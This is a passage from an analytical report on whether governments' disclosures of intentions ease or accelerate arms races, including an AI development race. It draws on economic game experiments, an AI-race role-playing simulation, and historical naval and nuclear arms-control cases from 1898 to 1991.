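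GRIT also worked when people chose after the opponent, an order that made the opponent's cooperation especially easy to exploit. A state that discloses first risks being exploited in a similar way. Without GRIT, people who chose second cooperated less than the others.

The experiment can't show how much the announcement itself contributed, because the GRIT opponent also behaved differently in the second block. An experimenter would need to compare two opponents that make the same moves, where only one opponent announces them. The opponent was also a program with a fixed plan, whereas a government that tries GRIT has to keep it up while its own critics demand that it stop.

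### Pledges that other players can grade

Announcements can also set a standard for judging later conduct. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether public judgement makes people promise more and then do more. They modelled their game on the design of the Paris climate agreement, but the instructions to players did not mention climate change.

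The players were 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of five. Each had 5 chips worth 10 cents and 15 worth €1, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 reduced the chance of this loss by 2 percentage points. Beyond 50, a contributed €1 chip was worth 45 cents to each of the five members, so the game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the group gained from the contribution but the contributor lost.

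Groups first chose a target, and members then made individual pledges. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Members contributed chips in two stages, and after each stage they could see what everyone had given. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another from 1 for very good to 6 for insufficient. Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. Everyone saw the average grade each member received from the others, but grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

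Grading raised students' ambitions more than their contributions. Without grading, students proposed an average target of 79 chips. Their proposals were about 13 chips higher when grading was due after the pledges or at the end. Pledges were higher in all three versions with grading, although the evidence was weaker. Contributions rose most when grading came at the end, by 19 per cent, which cut the average chance of the loss from 84 to 62 per cent. But each version had only about ten groups, so chance could explain the increase (p = 0.112). The other two versions also showed no significant increase.

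Students rewarded different things depending on when they gave the grades. Before anyone had contributed, a higher pledge earned a better grade. At the end, a student who had pledged more got a worse grade than one who had made the same contributions but pledged less. Reviewing governments too early can therefore reward them for promises they do not keep.

Selfish behaviour also seems to have spread, much as Unsafe moves did in the race. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five or fewer chips in the first stage as a free rider. The six least successful groups averaged 1.66 free riders each, compared with 0.09 in the eleven most successful. Students who had been willing to cooperate gave less in the second stage when they saw others free riding.

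Students could see all contributions even without grading, so the experiment measured what public judgement adds to transparency, not the effect of transparency itself. The small effect fits the earlier argument that disclosure changes little in a prisoner's dilemma when cheating goes unpunished.

### Pressure from a government's own public

The students lost nothing by getting a bad grade, but a government may lose support at home when other countries criticise it. Tingley and Tomz tested this with American adults in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*. In their first survey experiment, 2,884 participants read about a future in which the United States joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25 per cent. Each participant then read one of several accounts of what the government did next. In half of the accounts, many countries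 said that the United States should be ashamed.

| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Passed laws to cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Passed laws to cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, the government gained only 9 percentage points by keeping its whole promise instead of a small part of it. It gained about 30 points if other countries criticised it only when it fell short. Tingley and Tomz think criticism matters most when a government keeps part of its promise, because people feel ambivalent about partial compliance. People already disapprove of a government that does nothing, and may find criticism unfair if the government has kept its word.

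A government can limit its loss of approval by how it responds. In a follow-up experiment, the loss for a 5 per cent cut fell from 22 points to 8 when the government apologised and promised to do more, but only to 16 when it told other countries not to meddle. Criticism lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Whether the critics were American allies made no significant difference.

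These results offer some support for the idea that disclosure can create a public standard, but they do not show that voters punish a government for lagging behind a rival. The critics compared the United States with its own promise, and participants read nothing about whether another country had done better. Everyone in the criticism groups also read the criticism, which many voters would miss in practice. An autocratic government might respond differently.

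A public promise may also change opinion before anyone breaks it. Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, reported that Americans supported emission controls much more in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement, even though the agreement's goals were voluntary.

Climate policy experts have more faith in public comparison than the students' behaviour would justify. UC San Diego described a survey of more than 800 diplomatic and scientific experts who had registered for United Nations climate conferences. Among them, 77 per cent favoured using naming and shaming to compare countries' efforts, and 57 per cent expected it to have a substantial effect. They know the negotiations far better than students do, but they were predicting how governments would behave, and some may be reluctant to doubt a process they helped to build.

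### Simulated AI races

Role-playing games include some of the politics that simple experiments leave out. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, which they ran between 2020 and 2024. Players act as technology companies and governments, mainly those of the United States and China, all trying to develop radically transformative AI.

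The game sessions usually turned into races. Companies told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority internally, so their disclosures about safeguards were a poor guide to their conduct. Teams stole AI models and research secrets in most games. Companies tended to side with their own country, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

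Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, which usually happened only when governments intervened. Even after players agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they found it hard to trust one another and often deceived one another. Their experience supports verification more than simple announcements.

These findings are much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide. They are based on what the three lead facilitators recalled under structured questioning by a specialist in expert elicitation, so words like "often" and "usually" reflect the facilitators' impressions. The game's rules resemble a race, and its designers also wanted to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so frequent races and crises were to be expected. There was no comparison session in which teams could verify one another's work.

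The facilitators also noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. It is even harder to know whether someone playing China's leader behaves as that leader would.

### What these players can show about governments

Experiments with ordinary people can expose mistakes in arguments about how people in general behave. The online players' behaviour is a reason to doubt that higher risk will make competitors careful, and their copying is evidence against the claim that people always respond to recklessness with caution. These results don't show how often or how strongly governments copy each other.

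Governments may respond differently from the players in these games, partly because the stakes are higher. A player in the AI race game could lose a few pounds, while a government might fear for its survival. That fear could make leaders more careful, or more willing to gamble when they think they are losing. Governments also make decisions through advisers, ministries and armed forces that may disagree. And they remember decades of dealings with a rival, whereas most of the players were strangers who would never meet again.

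Openness was easier in the experiments than it is between states, because the software always reported players' moves truthfully and what they revealed did not help anyone attack them later. If public grading barely raised contributions under those conditions, grading alone is unlikely to do much between governments that can hide what they do. But states can also reward and punish each other in ways that the students could not, which might make a review more effective.

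Researchers could answer the most important open question by running the same race with some players who can see their rival's moves and others who can't. They could also show some players only their rival's safeguards and others only its progress. Testing officials alongside students would help show whether experience changes the response, although the officials would still be playing a game.

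## Historical cases in which disclosure was followed by agreement

Several governments have disclosed something to a rival before knowing how it would respond. In four well-known cases an agreement followed: the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the nuclear test ban of 1963, the opening of nuclear plants in Argentina and Brazil, and the end of the Cold War. Because all four ended in agreement, they can show how disclosure might help but not how often it does.

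### Washington, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning new battleships and battle cruisers. President Harding invited them to Washington, along with France and Italy, to discuss limits. On 12 November 1921 his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by announcing which ships the United States would scrap. He then listed the ships he wanted Britain and Japan to scrap.

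Harding and Hughes (1921) set out the plan in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*. Nobody would build capital ships for ten years, and the three navies would keep roughly their existing relative strengths. The table combines their figures with those that The Spectator (1921) printed a week later.

| | New ships given up | Old ships scrapped | Total tonnage | Ships left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
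| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 | 10 |

Japan would also cancel eight ships it had not yet started. Britain's four new ships were still only on order, although it had already spent money on them.

Hughes disclosed intentions by telling the other governments how much the United States would give up, which they had not known. The ships were not secret, and he told the delegates that governments could no longer content themselves "with investigations, with statistics, with reports" because they already knew the essential facts.

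Hughes's offer required little immediate sacrifice from the United States, because it would scrap its 15 new ships only if the other powers accepted the plan. If they had refused, American shipyards could have finished the ships, on which the country had already spent more than $330 million. Some were over 80 per cent complete. But Hughes did reveal, before hearing anyone else's terms, how far he was willing to go, and because the offer was public, he could not have withdrawn it without embarrassment.

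The response was quick, partly because Hughes had kept his plan secret until he spoke. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History*, the head of the British delegation, Arthur Balfour, had to work out his country's policy as he sat waiting to reply. Britain and Japan accepted the plan in principle three days later. Japan then bargained for 3.5 tons of capital ships, instead of the 3 Hughes had offered, for every 5 American and 5 British tons. It also wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list for scrapping.

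In December Japan accepted the lower ratio. In return it kept the *Mutsu*, and the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases on many of their islands in the western Pacific. A smaller Japanese fleet was much safer if its rivals had no strong bases nearby. The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922.

Hughes's plan required each government to report the name, size and construction dates of every replacement ship. The Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors because rivals could check these reports themselves. Coe and Vaynman quote a French remark that it was hard to lay a ship's keel "without the world knowing it". Hughes did not propose limits on naval aircraft, because a country could easily adapt commercial planes for military use.

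Budget pressure is the best alternative explanation for the agreement. Harding told the delegates that "the cold, hard facts of excessive cost" would push them towards smaller navies even if nothing else did. Congress was also reluctant to pay for a large fleet. After 1922 Britain and Japan built many cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number, and the United States failed to keep up. The real balance slipped from 5-5-3 almost to 5-4-3, according to the U.S. Department of Defense history's estimate. Congress might therefore never have paid to complete the ships that Hughes gave up. A rival who suspected this would have learned little about American aims from his offer.

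Britain and Japan also had good reason to accept the treaty, whatever they thought of American motives. Japan was the weakest of the three and would have fallen far behind in a shipbuilding race. The American and British navies privately agreed that the treaty left Britain notably stronger at sea than the United States.

The other rival explanation is that the United States was reading Japan's telegrams. The Black Chamber, a codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, according to the U.S. Army. American negotiators learned from these messages the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept, which helped them hold out for it. But Japan might have accepted that ratio anyway. Britain and the United States both demanded the same ratio, and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit without access to the telegrams.

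Codebreaking also cannot explain why Britain agreed, since Yardley's bureau had little success against secret British codes. Intelligence also achieves little when rivals want different things. At the Geneva conference in 1927, Britain read all the main American and Japanese code systems, but the talks still collapsed over cruisers. In Washington, the telegrams probably affected the ratio, and the need to save money made all three governments willing to make a deal. Hughes's openness best explains why they agreed so quickly on such large cuts, because he gave them a complete plan in front of a public that wanted one.

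Britain later showed the danger of unconditional concessions. Before the London naval conference of 1930, Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald accepted many American demands, hoping to win support for wider disarmament. His concessions made the conference possible but left Britain in a weak bargaining position. He even gave American officials exact copies of British diplomatic telegrams, which would have helped codebreakers reconstruct British codebooks. Fortunately for Britain, the United States had closed Yardley's bureau several months before the conference.

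### The test ban of 1963

Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric nuclear tests followed an earlier pause in testing. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. Eisenhower offered a one-year suspension from that October, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then carried out no full-scale tests for nearly three years. But their talks on a permanent ban stalled over inspections, as Kimball and Boese (2003) recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

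In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, adding, "We will not be the first to resume." According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, his stated purpose was to show America's "good faith".

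Kennedy's promise required the United States to give up very little, for a reason he did not mention. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, a government summary written that year, American officials expected the Soviet Union to start a new series of atmospheric tests soon, but the United States would not be ready for its own until the summer of 1964. The promise therefore covered about a year in which the United States could not have tested anyway, and it might persuade the Soviet Union to give up tests it could carry out. The United States also continued its preparations. Eight days after the speech, officials at a planning meeting made decisions about overseas atmospheric tests, according to a list of documents published by the U.S. State Department.

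The Soviet Union responded within weeks. The two governments agreed on 20 June to set up a crisis hotline. On 2 July Khrushchev offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished a treaty in ten days, and ministers signed it on 5 August. Khrushchev told the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that Kennedy's speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt".

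The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this episode the "Kennedy experiment" because he saw it as a real test of Osgood's idea that small unilateral steps can start a cycle of concessions. In his account, Kennedy took a first step, Khrushchev answered by halting production of strategic bombers, and further exchanges followed. He thought the process stalled that autumn because it had raised hopes too high and alarmed West Germany, and because the American election was approaching.

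The Harvard Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) also argues that Kennedy's halt "quickly led to" the treaty, and recommends a comparable gesture towards Iran. According to an article in Russia Matters, in the following months both sides announced, without negotiating the details, cuts in military spending and the production of nuclear material, as well as small troop withdrawals.

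But diplomacy was under way before the speech. On 30 April Khrushchev agreed to receive a personal representative of the president, according to the notes to Kennedy's *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. By the time Kennedy spoke, he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had agreed to hold the test-ban talks in Moscow that the speech announced, so the speech could not have caused them.

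The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the obvious alternative explanation. Kimball and Boese think it left both superpowers eager to reduce tension. In December 1962, six months before Kennedy's speech, Khrushchev gave up his absolute opposition to inspections. But he would accept only two or three, and the United States wanted more, so the two sides remained deadlocked even though fear of another crisis had made them willing to negotiate.

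They escaped this problem by leaving out underground tests, the only kind the United States thought it needed inspectors to detect. Khrushchev refused even a single inspection once the Moscow talks began. He compared American assurances that inspectors would not spy to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon. The Soviet experts on underground tests were apparently away and did not answer calls from American colleagues.

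Kennedy and Macmillan had already proposed an atmospheric ban, which left out underground tests and required no inspections, in September 1961, and Khrushchev had rejected it. By July 1963 he had changed his mind. Kennedy's speech came between the two decisions, but so did the Cuban crisis, and in 1961 the Soviet Union had only just begun a new series of tests. Khrushchev also had a new reason to want a treaty in 1963. Another U.S. State Department *Editorial Note* quotes an assessment that he would use it to isolate China, which refused to join. The treaty did deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China, according to the National Security Archive (2003).

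American diplomats also gave Khrushchev a military reason to accept. According to the August memorandum, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson had apparently told the Soviet ambassador that the United States was ahead in tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons and that a treaty banning atmospheric tests would let the Soviet Union catch up. The memorandum leaves unclear whether Thompson had also suggested that the United States would hold back its underground tests.

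If Thompson did make that suggestion, Kennedy soon undermined it when he won the Joint Chiefs' support for the treaty by promising them a comprehensive programme of underground tests. According to the memorandum, the Soviets must regard this as a "low blow". To win its own military's support for an agreement, a government may have to make public promises that contradict its private reassurances to a rival.

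Kennedy's speech probably improved the atmosphere and may have led Khrushchev to make his offer sooner, but the evidence that it caused the treaty is weak. The treaty moved the superpowers' tests underground, where they continued for three more decades. Radioactive fallout declined sharply, but Kimball and Boese think the treaty also weakened public pressure for a complete ban because it removed the most visible part of the arms race.

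### Argentina and Brazil, 1985–91

Argentina and Brazil were also competing in a dangerous technology, but neither had built a nuclear weapon. Under military rule, both had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had worked on enriching uranium without international inspections. Enrichment can also produce material for bombs, so each country had some reason to worry about the other.

In November 1983 Argentina's outgoing military government told the president of Brazil that it could enrich uranium, and then announced it publicly. Two years later the new civilian presidents of Argentina and Brazil, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, met at Foz do Iguaçu and declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful. In July 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney the once-secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. That September Sarney told Alfonsín, before telling the public, that Brazil could now enrich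 uranium too. In April 1988 Sarney invited Alfonsín to the Brazilian navy's enrichment site at Iperó.

The hosts risked revealing technical secrets that their scientists had spent years acquiring. Brazil's navy also hoped to use its uranium in submarines. But presidential visits are much less intrusive than inspections, because a visiting president sees only what the host chooses to show.

Argentina and Brazil exchanged visits to their nuclear sites, but several years passed before they agreed on regular checks. In November 1990 their new presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, approved a common system of accounting for nuclear material. A treaty signed in July 1991 banned nuclear explosives and set up a joint inspection agency, ABACC, through which Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. That December both countries signed an agreement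 with ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency that also opened their plants to international inspectors.

The return of democracy is a strong rival explanation. Civilians replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The new presidents wanted to control their armed forces, and showing a secret programme to a neighbour helped bring it under civilian control. But relations had begun to improve under the generals, who settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Democracy probably made the later disclosures easier, but it cannot explain the earlier cooperation.

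The weakness of the military rivalry may matter more. Argentina and Brazil had no serious territorial dispute, and neither expected the other to attack soon. Each could survive a mistake about the other's intentions, so it needed only modest confidence before holding back. Both were also heavily in debt and wanted technology that foreign governments were reluctant to sell them without inspections.

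The visits still seem to have helped, because they let each government see that the other would accept scrutiny before either agreed to inspections. But they were poor verification. In 1986 a Brazilian newspaper reported a deep shaft at an air force base at Cachimbo that looked suitable for a nuclear test. The visits did not settle what the shaft was for, and Collor had it publicly sealed only in 1990. A rival relying only on guided tours could have missed such a site.

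### The end of the Cold War, 1985–91

Mikhail Gorbachev's first major gesture failed. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Gorbachev extended the pause several times, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. The United States did not begin a moratorium until October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

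This pause was a greater sacrifice than Kennedy's. It covered underground tests as well as atmospheric ones, and the Soviet Union kept it up for more than 18 months while the United States gained new test data. American officials dismissed it as propaganda. They pointed out that the Soviet Union had completed a burst of tests just before the pause, could resume whenever it liked, and had not agreed to adequate checks. They also had reasons to keep testing that better information about Soviet intentions could not remove, including the development of new warheads and research on missile defence.

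In July 1986 Gorbachev let American seismologists install instruments in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Khrushchev had refused to allow this in 1963. The seismologists came under an agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group. The American government was not a party to the agreement.

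The seismologists could show that foreign instruments would work on Soviet soil, but when Soviet tests resumed, the Soviet authorities made the Americans switch their instruments off during the explosions. The project did not persuade Washington to stop testing, but it had a slower, less direct influence. In 1988 the two governments each measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they ratified two older treaties that limited the size of underground explosions. The private project was not solely responsible for these steps, but it had weakened the claim that the Soviet Union would never admit foreign monitors.

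The Soviet Union accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe in September 1986. A breakthrough on missiles followed in December 1987, when Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF Treaty. The two sides exchanged detailed lists of their missiles and bases, then let inspectors check them, so neither had to accept the other's disclosures on trust. Each could also station monitors outside one of the other's missile plants.

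Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, all by the middle of 1991. Gorbachev also dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles include limits on Reagan's missile defence programme. These concessions were much harder to dismiss than the test moratorium, because a country that has destroyed its missiles under inspection cannot quickly undo that.

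In the last exchange, the United States moved first. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the country would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals and another one-year moratorium on nuclear tests. The two governments signed no treaty on these weapons and set up no inspections.

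Bush's announcement is a less perfect example of Osgood's strategy than it appears, because both leaders had an unusual motive. A group of Soviet officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the Soviet Union was breaking apart with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across its territory. Both governments wanted to collect those weapons before somebody lost control of them. The United States also gave up little by withdrawing its own short-range weapons, because the Soviet army it had planned to use them against was leaving central Europe. Because there were no inspections, other governments were left with no reliable way to confirm how fully Russia carried out its part.

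Economic strain is a good explanation for the Soviet Union's missile cuts. Its economy was struggling to support its armed forces, and the American military build-up of the early 1980s threatened to make the competition more expensive. But the strain does not explain well why the Soviet Union became more open and accepted inspections, because a government short of money can scrap missiles without letting its enemy inspect the process. Gorbachev wanted the United States to believe that the cuts were real, so that he could reduce the threat to his own country.

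A change in leadership explains more. Gorbachev had different aims from his predecessors and might have pursued both arms cuts and openness whatever his rivals did. The disclosures were still relevant, because the American government had to find out that Soviet aims had changed. But American inspections of missile bases did not prove that the Soviet Union was honest about everything, and it was secretly developing biological weapons throughout these years.

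### Which disclosures worked, and for whom

These disclosures worked in different ways, and the state that made them was not always in the same position.

| Disclosure | How it may have helped | Position of the discloser | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes's list of ships, 1921 | Offered a complete bargain in public | Close to Britain and ahead of Japan, with the largest building programme | Pressure on budgets |
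| Kennedy's pledge, 1963 | Gave some reassurance before talks | Ahead | The Cuban crisis |
| Visits between Argentina and Brazil, 1987–88 | Reassured both sides before regular inspections | Roughly equal | Democracy and a weak rivalry |
| Gorbachev's missile data and inspections, 1987 | Made cuts credible | Roughly equal in nuclear weapons, behind in wealth and technology | Economic strain and a change of leadership |
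| Bush's withdrawals, 1991 | Let both sides act on a shared danger | Ahead | The collapse of the Soviet Union |

How much a state gives up in a disclosure does not predict how its rival will respond. Kennedy gave up tests that he was not ready to carry out, and a treaty followed within two months, while Gorbachev gave up a year and a half of tests and the United States did not respond in kind. Signaling theories explain how a state can prove its good intentions by giving something up, but the rival must also want what the state is offering. Khrushchev already wanted a limited agreement by the summer of 1963, whereas the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing even if the Soviet Union stopped.

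The inspections of the 1980s are the clearest evidence that disclosure itself changed what rivals could agree to. Without them, the United States would have had to trust what the Soviet Union said about its mobile missiles. In the Washington Naval Treaty and the 1963 test ban, governments avoided this problem by limiting things that outsiders could already observe. That made agreement easier, but governments then competed by building cruisers and testing underground. A government that cares about the whole race therefore has to ask which activities an agreement will leave unrestricted, as well as whether its rival will comply.

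Every state that disclosed in these cases was strong enough to survive a single betrayal. Even Gorbachev, whose economy was in trouble, kept thousands of long-range nuclear missiles while he gave up the shorter-range ones. The cases therefore offer little reassurance to a state that is far behind and fears an attack if it reveals its weakness. They offer more to a state that is ahead or level and would be safe even if its rival didn't respond, particularly if the rival has already shown that it is looking for a way out of the competition. Khrushchev had done so in his December 1962 letter about inspections, six months before Kennedy's speech.

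## Historical cases in which disclosure brought no agreement or sped up the race

A rival that does not want to end a competition can use a disclosure to plan its next move. Before the First World War, Germany published its shipbuilding plans as law, and Britain used them to calculate how many more ships it needed. In later cases, governments offered openness only after a race had begun, or on terms that their rivals had good reason to refuse. These failures, like the successes, cannot show how often disclosure works.

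### The Anglo-German naval race, 1898–1914

Germany disclosed its naval plans in unusual detail. Its navy laws of 1898 and 1900 provided for a fleet of 38 battleships, and a law of 1908 set the pace of building until 1917. Germany would start four capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) a year for four years, then two a year for six. Sondhaus calculates in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this schedule raised the planned total to 58. Anyone could read the plan in November 1907, three months before the German parliament approved it.

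Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, lost little by publishing these numbers. Putting the plan into law protected his budget, because parliament could not easily cut ships it had already approved. The disclosure was also partly a threat. Tirpitz wanted Britain to know the fleet was coming because he expected it to make Britain treat Germany as an equal world power. His colleague Capelle (1911), in *The Goals of the German Battle Fleet*, reasoned that Britain could not keep up an arms race for ever and would have to make an agreement if it also ruled out war.

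Britain did not react at once. It planned only two capital ships for 1908–09 because it was already ahead in dreadnoughts, the new battleships that had made older ones obsolete. But in March 1909 the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Parliament that Germany would have 33 dreadnoughts when it completed its plan. That would be the most powerful fleet the world had yet seen, he said, and Britain would have to rebuild its own (Hansard, 1909).

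German officials told the British that they would build the same number of ships whatever Britain did, and the British replied that their own number had to depend on Germany's. According to Grey, the two sides could say all this "without interrupting the harmony of an after-dinner conversation". They understood each other well but still competed, because Britain insisted on superiority. Grey argued that a stronger German navy, backed by the German army, would threaten Britain's existence, while the British navy could never threaten Germany in the same way.

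But the law did not reveal how fast German shipyards were working, which caused a panic. British intelligence reported that Germany had secretly started some ships early. In January 1909 Grey told the German ambassador that Germany could have from 13 to 21 capital ships by 1912. On 10 March he proposed that each country's naval attaché inspect the other's shipyards. Germany refused because Tirpitz wanted to hide the size and quality of his latest designs.

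A week later Tirpitz announced that Germany would have only 13 ships, and not until late 1912. Sondhaus thinks the announcement would have done more good two months earlier. He finds from shipbuilding records that Germany had not accelerated its programme, although work on one ship began a month ahead of schedule.

The secrecy may have led Britain to build four more ships than it otherwise would have. In early 1909 Britain had 12 capital ships finished or under construction. Starting four more would have given it 16, enough against 13 German ships but not against the 17 the government expected. The government therefore planned four and reserved the right to add another four, which it did in July. By then it was also worried about new Italian and Austrian battleships, so bad information about Germany was not the only reason. Grey had told Parliament that even a lack of information could be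 a reason to build.

Talks on exchanging naval information made slow progress. Britain's new attaché in Berlin, Captain Hugh Watson, promoted the idea so eagerly from August 1910 that the Foreign Office reprimanded him for meddling in politics (Seligmann, 2024, *Pulling Away from the Precipice*). In April 1911, the Evening Post reported that the British and German governments had agreed to an exchange in principle (*Germany and Britain*, 1911). They were still negotiating a year later (Hansard, 1912), and never put an exchange into practice.

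Winston Churchill, who took charge of the navy in 1911, disclosed Britain's intentions. In a speech recorded in Hansard as *Navy Estimates 1912-13*, he promised to describe the naval situation "with perfect openness". Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany. If Germany added two ships to its programme, Britain would add four, and if Germany dropped ships, Britain would make corresponding cuts. He suggested a "holiday" in 1913, when Germany would cancel three ships and Britain five.

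This announcement required little sacrifice from Britain, which was ahead and would stay ahead if both sides took the holiday. Churchill also kept the number of new submarines secret because the number would have helped others guess their type. Germany went ahead with its planned expansion, and Churchill then asked Parliament for more money, naming the new German law as the direct cause (Hansard, *Additional Number of Men and Boys*).

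Churchill repeated his offer of a naval holiday in later years. The International Churchill Society regards it as an earnest attempt to stop the race, while Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, dismisses the later talk of holidays as propaganda. Churchill may have been sincere, but Germany had little reason to accept an offer that would freeze Britain's lead.

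By 1909 the ship ratios that Britain and Germany would accept were not far apart. That September Tirpitz was willing to let Britain build 15 capital ships for every 10 German ones, and Churchill later announced a ratio of 16 to 10. But Tirpitz wanted Britain's total to include ships paid for by its dominions, such as Australia. German naval planners believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance of winning, so a ratio that satisfied them gave them a real prospect of defeating Britain. The German chancellor also wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, which would have threatened its understandings with France and Russia.

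Domestic politics offers another explanation for the race. Bönker describes how navy leagues, shipbuilders, newspapers and political parties made it hard for either government to build less. Some historians of the Royal Navy also think Germany influenced British policy less than the traditional account suggests. Even so, Britain entered the war with 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers finished or under construction, and Germany with 26. Because Germany published its plan, Britain had time to respond to a challenge it would have resisted anyway.

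### The atomic bomb, 1944–46

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before anyone used it. He joined the Allied project after escaping occupied Denmark in 1943. He thought physicists elsewhere would soon work out how to build one, so secrecy would gain little time and would make Stalin distrust his allies. Bohr did not propose sharing the bomb's design. He hoped an early approach would open the way to international control, which would require countries to be much more open about their research and industry.

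Prime Minister Churchill reacted badly when Bohr put this to him in May 1944. President Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic in August, but in September he and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Disclosure would have given away very little, because Soviet spies were already reporting from inside the project.

Stalin's allies first told him about the atomic bomb at the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, less than two weeks before the United States used it. President Truman said that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but not that it was atomic. Stalin showed little interest, and his scientists were already working on their own bomb.

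The United States then told the world far more than it had told Stalin. On 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army released a history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report covered the physics, the main ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and the organisation of the work, but left out the design of the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to draw a clear line between what its scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret.

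The Smyth Report saved foreign scientists some effort by showing which production methods had worked, and a Russian translation soon appeared. But it does not explain why the Soviet Union sped up its own project. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the destruction of Hiroshima had shown him what an atomic bomb could do, Stalin set up a powerful committee to build one. His spies had also told him things that the report left out.

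Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, proposed something closer to Bohr's idea on 11 September 1945. He wanted the United States to approach the Soviet Union directly, with British support, and offer to stop making bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to make any. He warned that the Soviet Union would only become more suspicious if the United States negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". Truman's cabinet split, and some members saw the proposal as a plan to give away the secret. Truman took the matter to the United Nations instead.

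In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with uranium mining. No country would be able to use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

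The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory while the United States still had the bomb. If the talks had collapsed halfway, the Americans would have kept their weapons and learned where Soviet mines and factories were. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons. This would have left the United States without bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. The plan stalled at the end of the year when the Soviet Union and Poland refused to support it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

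Nobody tried what Bohr had proposed, so it is hard to call this a failed attempt at openness. The United States kept the bomb secret from its Soviet ally during the war, then published a technical history without making an offer, and finally made an offer that required the Soviets to open up first. Bohr's approach might have failed too, because Stalin wanted his own bomb and ran a closed society that foreign inspectors would have exposed. But approaching Stalin early would have shown whether he was interested in controls, at a time when the United States had little left to hide from him.

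### Open Skies, 1955

President Eisenhower proposed mutual openness again at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange complete plans of their military bases, and each would let the other photograph its territory from the air. He argued that this would protect both countries from surprise attack. Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, told him the same day that it was a plan for spying.

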